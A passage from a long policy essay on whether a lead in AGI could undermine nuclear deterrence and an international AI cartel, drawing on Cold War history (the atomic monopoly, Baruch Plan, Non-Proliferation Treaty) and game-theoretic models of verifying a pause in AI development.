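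### Whether a large AI lead could defeat the countermeasures

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI will make a disarming strike feasible sooner. He believes nuclear deterrence has lasted because such a strike has been too expensive, and that no physical law prevents one. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, engineering and paperwork behind military hardware and cut the hardware's cost by a factor of ten. A leader could then afford several enormous projects at once.

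To find submarines, Pimpale proposes large constellations of satellites. Some would use radar to look for the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface in certain conditions. These radar satellites could also follow mobile launchers on land. Other satellites would use lasers to detect submarines as deep as 200 meters, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking. Winter-Levy doubts that these systems would cover enough of the ocean. Underwater drones have little endurance and can't easily communicate in secret, and a worldwide network would have to include waters where the rival could sabotage it.

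The estimate of a tenfold saving is also uncertain. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half. A tenfold saving would also require production, the remaining 31% to 51%, to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this to come from cheaper parts. A device that detects which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. He may be right, but the savings would have to spread through the whole supply chain.

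A rival can respond by building more silos, launchers and submarines. Pimpale thinks it would eventually lose this contest, because each new weapon would cost the rival more than it would cost the leader to counter. He gives less weight to how cheap some of the rival's countermeasures are. Lalwani points out that a state can hang netting over roads or build dummy trucks without advanced AI. If a dummy cost a hundredth as much as a real launcher, the leader would need to track each dummy very cheaply or learn to tell it from a real launcher.

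A superhuman AI might do that, perhaps by noticing a difference in weight or movement that the defender had overlooked. It might also invent a new way of detecting submarines. No one can rule out either possibility. But the leader would still have to risk its cities on an invention it had never used against the real target, and Lalwani questions whether a president would simply trust an AI system's assessment that it would work.

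In Winter-Levy's account, the outcome then depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast other states adapt. The largest projects would be slow and easy to see. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation until 2028, and a lead of four to eight months is far too short to fill the ocean with sensors. A leader could act sooner, and in secret, if better software found launchers in images that its satellites already collected, because rivals would see no new satellites or factories. Such a sudden improvement in analysis is probably the most worrying route to a disarming strike, though it would endanger truck-mounted launchers much more than submarines.

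Even then, an armed force would have to check the results, change its plans and coordinate an attack on hundreds of targets. Institutions usually do this far more slowly than technology changes. Winter-Levy thinks such delays would outlast many of the technical obstacles, but he says their length can't be known.

### Shooting down the missiles

A strike would not have to be perfect if the attacker could intercept the warheads that survived it, and even a mediocre defense could help a very good strike a lot. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 single-warhead launchers has a 13% chance of escaping all damage. Adding a defense that stops 90% of the warheads fired at it cuts each launcher's chance of getting a warhead through from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the attacker's chance of escaping all damage to 82%.

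The same defense would be far less effective if a submarine escaped. Against 100 warheads from one boat, it would let about ten through, and its chance of stopping all of them would be about one in 38,000. Even a defense that stopped 99% of warheads would have only a 37% chance of stopping all 100. Without a first strike, interceptors would have to perform much better still to protect a country, since Russia and China could fire hundreds of missiles.

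Cost has always favored the side firing the missiles. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI reduced the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale suggests putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea from the 1980s that the United States abandoned because of its cost and has revived in its Golden Dome program.

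Decoys could undo much of this saving. If each missile released ten cheap decoys that the defense couldn't tell from the warhead, the defense would need eleven interceptors per missile, at a cost of $1.1 million. AI could help sort warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on what the rival's decoys look like. The rival can hide that data, or behave misleadingly in missile tests it knows others are watching.

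Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States is talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might block North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's. A tenfold saving would bring that down to $350 billion, which is affordable, but the system still wouldn't stop a major power.

A rival could also avoid the interceptors. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably and weapons that travel partway around the world in orbit before coming down. Even against a perfect missile shield, a state could release nuclear-armed underwater drones near a port or smuggle small bombs into the country. Fearon notes that smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. A leader would therefore need near-perfect control of its coasts and borders as well as its skies, and would need to know that it had missed nothing.

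### Attacking the chain of command

A leader might try to use a cyberattack to stop a rival from ordering a launch, which would make the rival's arsenal useless without destroying it. AI's progress in hacking makes this route harder to dismiss than the others. In hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the best American models got through most of a simulated attack on a corporate network and succeeded in about half of their attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser. So AI can now carry out long intrusions with little help and exploit flaws in software that skilled programmers maintain.

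These results don't show that AI can get into a nuclear command system. The corporate network was a simulation that the model could reach from the start, and anyone can download and study the browser's software. A nuclear command system runs on secret equipment, much of it cut off from outside networks, and its operators watch for intruders. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and several kinds of radio link, and a successful attack would have to disable enough of them at the same time.

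Malware can reach computers that are not connected to the internet, as the Stuxnet worm did when it damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges. Fearon cites Stuxnet as an example of how software might disable weapons themselves, but he expects most such effects to be temporary because the victim will repair its systems. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were complete.

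The attacker would also have trouble testing its software. Trying it on the real network would risk discovery, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could build a copy of the network, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The software might also need to stay inside the real network for a long time, which would give the defender more chances to notice it.

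Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet Perimeter system. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

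Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be most useful for delaying a rival's response. If it confused early-warning systems or held up orders by half an hour, missiles would stay in their silos and launchers in their garages while the attacker's warheads were in flight. A cyberattack probably could not eliminate a nuclear power on its own, but it could improve the odds of a physical strike that was already close to working.

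### When a few surviving weapons might be acceptable

This section has so far treated an attack as a failure if even one missile survives, but some strategists would call it a success if it left a rival with five weapons instead of 300. This view, known as damage limitation, has long shaped American policy. Its supporters think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that rivals are more likely to believe a state's threats if it can limit the damage it would suffer. Most academics who study deterrence disagree. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that extra nuclear capability adds little once both sides can be sure of retaliating.

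The disagreement matters for an AI agreement because how bad failure would be determines how sure of success a state must be before it cheats. In the earlier model, a state that valued the next period at 0.9 of this one needed to be 88% sure of success when failure brought it −50 in every later period. If AI reduced the expected damage enough to change that to −5, the state would need to be only 52% sure. Weapons improvements that fall well short of allowing a splendid first strike could therefore still weaken an agreement, if the leader rated the loss of a few cities at −5 rather than −50.

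Few leaders seem to have eliminated a nuclear-armed rival. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter, since the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy attributes this partly to public opinion and the wish not to be the aggressor. Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could weaken that restraint because a precise attack could use smaller warheads. He estimates that these might kill tens of thousands of people, rather than the tens of millions that Cold War planners expected.

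Overconfidence could make an attack more likely than its real chance of success justifies. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works and become less likely to look for its errors. He is writing about particular military uses of AI, not AGI, and he says there is not yet enough evidence to measure their effect on nuclear stability. But a government whose AI had just made a series of astonishing discoveries would be prone to this mistake.

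Fearon thinks a deliberate attack outside a crisis is unlikely even if the odds of success improve. He worries more about a crisis in which each side already fears the other will strike. Measures that protect an arsenal can make such a crisis more dangerous. A state that fears for its launchers may drive them faster, let junior officers fire them, or cut steps between a warning and a launch. Horowitz expects states to take fewer of these risks with AI when they are confident their weapons would survive an attack.

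### Dominating a rival without disarming it

The second problem on Mitre and Predd's list is that AGI could shift the global balance of power. One version of this fear is that the first country to automate most work would grow fast enough to leave all other countries behind without attacking any of them.

A head start alone would not have this effect. If two equal economies both doubled every year after automating, and one began a year earlier, it would stay twice as large as the other. Its relative lead would grow if growth accelerated as robots and AI researchers built more robots and AI researchers. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the last, the early starter would still be twice as large after one year, but about nine times as large after four years and 30 times as large after four and a half. It would then produce 97% of their combined output.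 Shortages of materials, energy and land would eventually stop growth from accelerating, but a year's lead could become a very large gap before then.

Fearon uses North Korea to argue that nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one. Its population is 7% of America's, and the American economy is almost 1,000 times larger, yet nobody can safely invade it. The United States and its allies have also been unable to make it give up its weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a country like this would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

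Fearon explains the change by comparing a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more can outbid a richer one, and few states care about anything as much as their own survival. On this view, the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if deterrence survives, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) also argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*.

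Conventional superiority has the same limit. AGI might give a state better drones, better targeting and far more productive arms factories, which it could use to take disputed land or an island that its rival did not consider vital. If it threatened the rival's government, the rival could still turn to nuclear weapons. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) warns that preventing nuclear use in conventional wars will be much harder than most analysts believe, which gives the stronger side another reason to hold back.

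The comparison with North Korea is imperfect because a country much richer than America is today might keep trying to build a reliable defense against large nuclear arsenals, which America's wealth has not yet bought. A $3.5 trillion project would take about the same share of an economy 30 times the size of today's as a $117 billion project takes now. Growth would not overcome nuclear deterrence by itself, but over many years it could fund one way of doing so, by paying for satellites, interceptors and border controls together, and for replacements each time the rival adapted.

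Mass influence would be different, because missiles don't help a government that doesn't know it is under attack or whose officials have changed sides. Fearon accepts that a state able to control minds or blackmail every important official could defeat nuclear deterrence. He considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division, as social media already has. A badly divided rival might be weaker and easier to bargain with, but it would still have working missiles and would be less predictable in a crisis.

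### Which routes would break the cartel's assumption

Vaynman and Volpe's cartel rests on the assumption that the first state to reach AGI could not eliminate the others. That assumption would fail if the state gained a reliable disarming strike, a defense that could stop every means of delivery, or control over a rival's leaders or command system for long enough to remove its weapons. The most likely threat combines better tracking, a delay in the rival's orders and a fairly good missile defense, with each making up for what the others miss. No published evidence shows that any state is close to achieving this against Russia or China, and a lead of less than a year would leave little time to build the hardware.

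Faster growth, better conventional forces and more persuasive propaganda would mostly shift the balance of power. The losing side might have to give up markets, allies and influence, so it would bargain harder over any agreement. But it could still punish an attempt to destroy it, and an agreement among rivals depends on that ability.

A large enough conventional advantage could be decisive by itself against members without nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe want the cartel to include other players, such as the European Union, and most EU members have no nuclear weapons of their own. These states would have to rely on an ally's promise to retaliate, and an ally has less reason to risk its own cities for another state's survival than for its own. The cartel's assumption could therefore hold between Washington and Beijing but fail for some of the states that were supposed to join them.

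## What the American atomic monopoly shows

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union was becoming its main rival and could not have retaliated with atomic weapons, yet the United States did not destroy it. This is the closest historical case to one state reaching AGI well before its rivals. Its implications for an AI cartel depend on whether American leaders were unable or unwilling to destroy the Soviet Union.

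### A monopoly with few usable bombs

The American stockpile grew slowly at first. It held 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, about 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The government did not release official totals for these years until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

Even these numbers overstate what was ready for use. In April 1947 the United States probably had the parts for seven bombs, with none fully assembled. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, describes the model that entered production that month as too large and heavy, slow to assemble and weak in the tail. Planners thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The United States did not have enough teams to assemble even the few it had, and Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned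 this in 1947, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

The United States was also poorly equipped to deliver its atomic bombs. In 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers that could carry one, and they would have needed overseas bases to reach their targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio. He later recalled that not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

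The monopoly did not give Washington much leverage either. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin four months later. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain in response, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

The stockpile grew faster after tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948. One new design got 75% more explosive power from the same amount of material, and in March 1949 the United States began making the first mass-produced bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb five months later. The United States had therefore spent most of its four-year lead turning the bomb from an invention into a usable military force.

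### What the Harmon report expected an attack to achieve

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. A committee of six officers, two from each service, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, reported in May 1949. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined the current war plan, which called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities in about 30 days. The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs were studying the chances of delivery separately.

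Even on that generous assumption, the committee did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but that the leadership would keep control and most of the population would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would slow it later. These conclusions were plausible, since the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war with Germany without surrendering.

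The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but thought nobody could predict the psychological effects with confidence. They also stressed that some industries, such as oil, would suffer much more than average. Both groups still thought the bomb was useful. Harmon and colleagues called it the only way to do serious damage quickly and recommended preparing to use it early. They expected it to help win a long war that armies and navies would also have to fight.

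The Soviet Union could deter an attack to some extent without atomic bombs because it could occupy much of Western Europe, which the United States wanted to protect. A state that falls behind in AGI might also be able to punish the leader by means other than AGI.

### Unable or unwilling

Some Americans considered attacking while the monopoly lasted. In 1946 the chemist Harold Urey, who had worked on the bomb, listed three possible responses to it: do nothing, attack before other countries had bombs of their own, or put atomic weapons under international control. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly widespread from 1945 to 1954, especially in the Air Force. Its supporters argued that the United States should use its superiority before it shrank.

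Proposals for preventive war became more public after the Soviet atomic test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel peace. A week later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. The Air Force suspended him, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

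NSC-68, a policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, gave both practical and moral reasons not to attack the Soviet Union first. It predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Because both arguments favored restraint, the monopoly years cannot show whether the moral argument alone would have been enough to prevent an attack.

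The years 1953 and 1954 are a better test, because the United States had more than 1,000 warheads by then and few Soviet bombers could reach it. In 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favorable moment. His government formally rejected preventive war the next year. Eisenhower also doubted that victory would be worth having, and asked a group of officers what the world would do with a ruined country from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

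His restraint suggests that unwillingness to attack mattered more as American power grew. That unwillingness was partly practical, since Soviet bombs could already have destroyed European cities. The case may also be a poor guide to AGI, which might let the leading state disable a rival's weapons without killing millions of people.

American leaders also misjudged how long they had. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that in 1944 two of the government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected the lead to last no more than three or four years. They were almost exactly right, but in July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

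In Bas and Coe's model of this situation, a state watches a rival's nuclear program and waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent, so the rival can sometimes surprise it by finishing sooner than expected. Vaynman and Volpe expect uncertainty about the length of a lead to discourage drastic action. That uncertainty may have had this effect in the late 1940s, but partly because officials overestimated how much time they had. If they had known in early 1949 that the monopoly would end that summer, they would have felt more pressure to act.

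### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States also tried to negotiate. In March 1946 a government report, shaped mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts of atomic production. Any country that built its own plant would then reveal that it was cheating. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

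Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added severe punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic," according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

The two sides also disagreed about who should give up what first. The Australian foreign minister's cable *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* describes Baruch's terms. Countries would first put working controls and punishments in place. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its knowledge. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all of them within three months, according to Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

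The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own program and opened its mines and factories to foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The inspectors might also have identified targets for American bombers. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its main counterweight to the Soviet army before anyone could check for a secret Soviet program. Truman told Baruch not to throw away the country's gun until the rest of the world could not arm against it.

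Smaller steps would have helped only partly. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* records that the UN told its negotiators to work in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. But at some stage the United States would have had to give up its last bombs, or the Soviet Union its chance of building any. Even without bombs, the Americans would still have known how to make them and could have rebuilt them faster than the Soviets could build their first.

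Perhaps no sequence of steps could have worked. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have abandoned it. Gromyko also thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that radical proposals for control can win broad support, though that support can be weak and cynical.

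The failure of the United States and the Soviet Union to reach an agreement is discouraging for an AI cartel because Vaynman and Volpe's main condition held at the time. The United States was ahead but could not eliminate the Soviet Union. The condition may be necessary for a cartel, but it is not sufficient. Both governments had to consider what a larger arsenal could do later, and neither trusted the other to stop building.

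### Planning a first strike and approaching Moscow

The United States kept a large nuclear advantage for more than a decade after its monopoly ended. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen of President Kennedy's national security staff outlined a limited first strike in which about 55 bombers would attack 88 targets, chiefly bomber bases and a few missile sites. The existing war plan would have killed more than half the Soviet population. Kaysen estimated that his plan would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens. Such a strike had become thinkable because new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared.

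A few Soviet weapons that survived a first strike could still have destroyed American cities, and shorter-range forces could have devastated Europe. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen told Kaysen he was crazy. Kennedy asked his commanders detailed questions about a first strike but did not order one. The Soviet Union was still far from parity with the United States, but by then it could probably do more damage than an American president would accept.

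In July 1963 President Kennedy sought Soviet help against China's nuclear program. Burr and Richelson reconstruct the American planning from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, had instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, and China tested a bomb the following month. In 1969 a Soviet official asked an American counterpart how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, and Washington did not encourage one.

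The superpowers agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, but neither would join the other in attacking a large country to keep it from getting the bomb. An AI cartel might find it similarly hard to use force against a major power that refused to join.

### How the superpowers colluded against proliferation

The superpowers cooperated more successfully on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Coe and Vaynman's 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combines two common explanations for it. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain in which most states give up the bomb because they prefer a world where their neighbors don't have it either. In the other, it is a cartel that the superpowers impose on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to argue that neither explanation is enough on its own. Some states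 will seek the bomb anyway, so the superpowers must coerce them, but they can manage this only if there are few of them.

In a published discussion, Coe explains why coercion was worthwhile (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Each superpower could gain by letting only its own allies have the bomb, but the other would respond by arming its allies too. Neither would then get much advantage, and both would lose influence over their newly armed allies.

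Suppose that when a superpower helps an ally get the bomb, it gains 3 but loses 2 in influence over that ally, and its rival loses 3. If only one superpower does this, it gains 1. If both do, each ends up with −2. Suppose they instead work together to stop the bomb from spreading, and each loses 0.2 for every determined state they coerce. With five such states, each superpower ends up with −1, which is better than −2. With more than ten, each loses more than 2, so enforcement is no longer worthwhile.

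Each superpower would still do best by arming its own ally while the other held back. But if they face this choice repeatedly, the earlier formula for cooperation implies that the agreement holds when each values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Each can credibly threaten to arm its own allies in return, because a rival's newly armed ally cannot destroy its ability to respond. This cartel therefore avoided the problem that would undo an AI agreement if one member could eliminate the others by cheating.

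In practice, the difficulties of enforcement were mostly political, since the United States had to press its own friends and sometimes threaten to withdraw aid. It was not always willing to do so. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and set aside its objections to the Pakistani nuclear program for a time.

The historical record supports much of this account. A committee that Johnson appointed in 1964 concluded that the United States could stop proliferation only with Soviet help. Coe and Vaynman also find support in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or violated it. They think the superpowers became willing to cooperate after seeing how much trouble nuclear-armed allies could cause, particularly France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. The political scientist Nicholas Miller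 gives more weight to China's 1964 test, which made American officials fear that other countries would follow. Coe replies that Kennedy had already begun discouraging allies from getting the bomb in 1961.

### Whether the advantage had to disappear first

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviewed the article in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald, doubts that difficult allies explain the change. He argues that the superpowers were forced to stabilize their relationship because the Soviet Union was gradually approaching parity and both sides were vulnerable. While the United States was safe from attack, it could share nuclear weapons with its European allies to strengthen them against Moscow. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, an ally with nuclear weapons might draw the United States into a war it could not survive.

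Nuti also thinks Moscow cared mainly about West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one would risk a third world war. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, after West Germany had joined the treaty, Moscow did not criticize it. Moscow's silence fits poorly with an account in which the superpowers enforce one rule for everyone.

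The two explanations are more compatible than this disagreement suggests. Coe and Vaynman show why both superpowers could gain by stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while Nuti explains why the superpowers had come to care more about preventing war than about strengthening their alliances. If Nuti is right, experience with troublesome allies would have had much less effect while the United States was still invulnerable.

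The dates broadly support the idea that such a cartel forms only after a first-mover advantage has gone. The Baruch Plan failed during the monopoly, and the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty when each could devastate the other. But cooperation did not have to wait for equal arsenals. The superpowers helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and they signed the test ban in 1963, when the United States still had many more weapons than the Soviet Union. Other changes may also have helped, including Stalin's death in 1953 and the arrival of spy satellites, which let each side check what the other was building, and a single case is not enough to separate these causes.

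If mutual vulnerability was the main cause, the United States and China could start in a better position than the superpowers did in 1946, because each can already reach the other's cities with nuclear weapons. An AI lead that threatened those weapons would remove this advantage. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, skeptics think American missile defense could similarly weaken the mutual vulnerability on which past cooperation rested.

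The atomic case is less reassuring about how quickly a lead in AI could become dangerous. The United States needed years to build enough bombs for a large attack because it had to produce scarce material and assemble each weapon slowly. A company with enough chips could start thousands of copies of a finished hacking model in a day.

Atomic bombs could not design better atomic bombs. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier, and that design could still destroy a city. A state that copied a four-year-old AGI might gain much less protection from it if the leader's systems had been improving themselves since then.

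## Secret cheating and the time left to respond

Governments that sign an agreement on AI could misjudge another member's secret program as badly as the CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb. How much that matters depends on how long they have to react once they discover the program.

Vaynman and Volpe's two conditions on cheating were that a leader cannot hide an advantage for long and that the advantage is limited. Together they amount to a single test. An agreement deters a breakout only if

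detection time + response time < time the breakout needs to become decisive.

Detection time runs from the first violation until the other members are sure enough to act. Response time runs from then until they recover their position, most obviously by restarting their own programs, or possibly by sabotaging the cheater's.

Suppose the members agree to stop training more powerful models and one of them secretly continues. It needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, because it also has to build new weapons. Inspectors take four months to find the secret program, and the other members take three more to restart their own training. They are training again five months before the cheater would gain a decisive lead, so it has little to gain by cheating.

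Suppose the cheater is working on software that could cripple its rivals through computers they already use, and needs only five months. With the same inspectors and response time, the others would be two months too late. Finding the program within one month would preserve the agreement. But if the cheater needed less than three months, even instant detection would not help, because restarting alone takes three months. If no breakout could eliminate a rival, the members could take as long as they liked to respond.

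### What inspections give away

Inspectors could find violations sooner if they had more access, but that access may make the inspected state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to prove that the state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The inspections proposed in the Baruch Plan posed this risk to the Soviet Union.

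In the formal model behind the article, one state can arm in secret and chooses whether to let the other monitor it. Monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but it also worsens the monitored state's prospects in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman prove that, without an agreement, this state stays closed even when its rival knows for certain that it is arming, because letting inspectors in would hurt its chances in a war. A government that refuses to open its AI data centers may therefore not be cheating.

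Their conditions for an agreement with inspections show how much exposure a state can accept. When arming is cheap and slow to succeed, the main condition is roughly that two amounts add up to no more than the total value the states have to share: what the inspecting state could expect from an attack after seeing inside its rival, and what the inspected state could get by shutting the inspectors out and going back to arming.

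Suppose the total is worth 10 and the inspected state could get 4 by shutting the inspectors out. If inspections let its rival expect 5 from an attack, an agreement is possible, because 5 plus 4 is less than 10. If inspections let the rival expect 7, no agreement is possible, however reliably the inspectors catch cheating, because 7 plus 4 is more than 10.

An inspection of a state's AI data center would show where the building is and how its operators protect it. It might also reveal training methods that help a rival catch up, or a way to steal the model.

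### Why AI falls in the dead zone

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some of it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that dual use hinders arms control mainly through its effect on information. In their account, this effect depends on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Arms control has the best prospects when the military version is easy to recognize and the technology has few other uses. Its prospects are worst in what they call the "dead zone", where the uses look alike and the technology is widespread. Inspectors then have to look closely to detect violations of an agreement, and are likely to see secrets unrelated to it.

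In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and contrast it with nuclear power. States could let international inspectors into their nuclear plants because the plants revealed little about their conventional forces. An inspector who examined an AI model's algorithms and training data might learn about both a company's products and an army's plans. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

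They also expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. Warships are easy to recognize today, partly because they need space for a crew. Adding missile launchers could turn a self-steering cargo ship into a crewless warship. Armies have already converted commercial drones for combat, as in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours.

This argument is stronger against limits on how armies use AI than against a pause in training. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, whatever the model is for. Inspectors could count the chips and check how much computing each data center does without deciding whether the result is civilian or military. Vaynman and Volpe expect that verifying limits on general-purpose models would still require disclosing algorithms and data. That is probably true of limits on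 what a model can do, but a limit on the amount of computing might require much less disclosure.

### How quickly a follower catches a halted leader

Even if inspectors can monitor a pause, the time they have to find a violation may shrink while everyone complies. The economist Li Gan built his model around this problem in response to proposals such as Plan A. In that plan, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040.

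Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field, so AGI lies somewhere in between. The leader's progress depends on how much computing power it puts into research and on how good its models already are, because better models speed up the research. Computing power doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and the second half of the scale takes only about three months.

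The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader. In Gan's main scenario, δ is 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At first, it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes, because the follower has less and less to copy. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, it closes a gap of G in

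T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is 3.9, the follower at first advances 4.9 times as fast as it would through its own research alone. This falls to about three times as fast when it has closed half the gap, and by the end its progress comes only from its own research. A follower that was six months behind while the leader was still moving therefore needs 12 months to catch up after the leader halts.

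Gan takes both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chooses the rate of diffusion to fit them. The six-month lead is close to current measurements, most of which put China four to eight months behind, but nobody has measured how long a Chinese laboratory would take to catch an American one that had stopped. If the lead were actually four months and the catch-up time were still 12, the simplified formula would put diffusion at 94% of the follower's progress. With an eight-month lead, it would be 58%.

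In the model, if both countries pause but keep adding chips, the gap in capability stays the same. However, a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power to cheat with, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years. Inspectors who always find a secret program within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

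### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

Faster detection is the obvious remedy, and Gan asks how much of it the two countries would be willing to pay for. He gives each country four payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances.

He derives these from assumptions about how much a country values survival and control, what development costs, and how likely a catastrophe is in each case. For example, survival is worth 1 and full control another 4. If both countries pause, they split control and face a 10% risk of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. In a race, the risk is 40% and the cost 0.8, so each gets 1.0.

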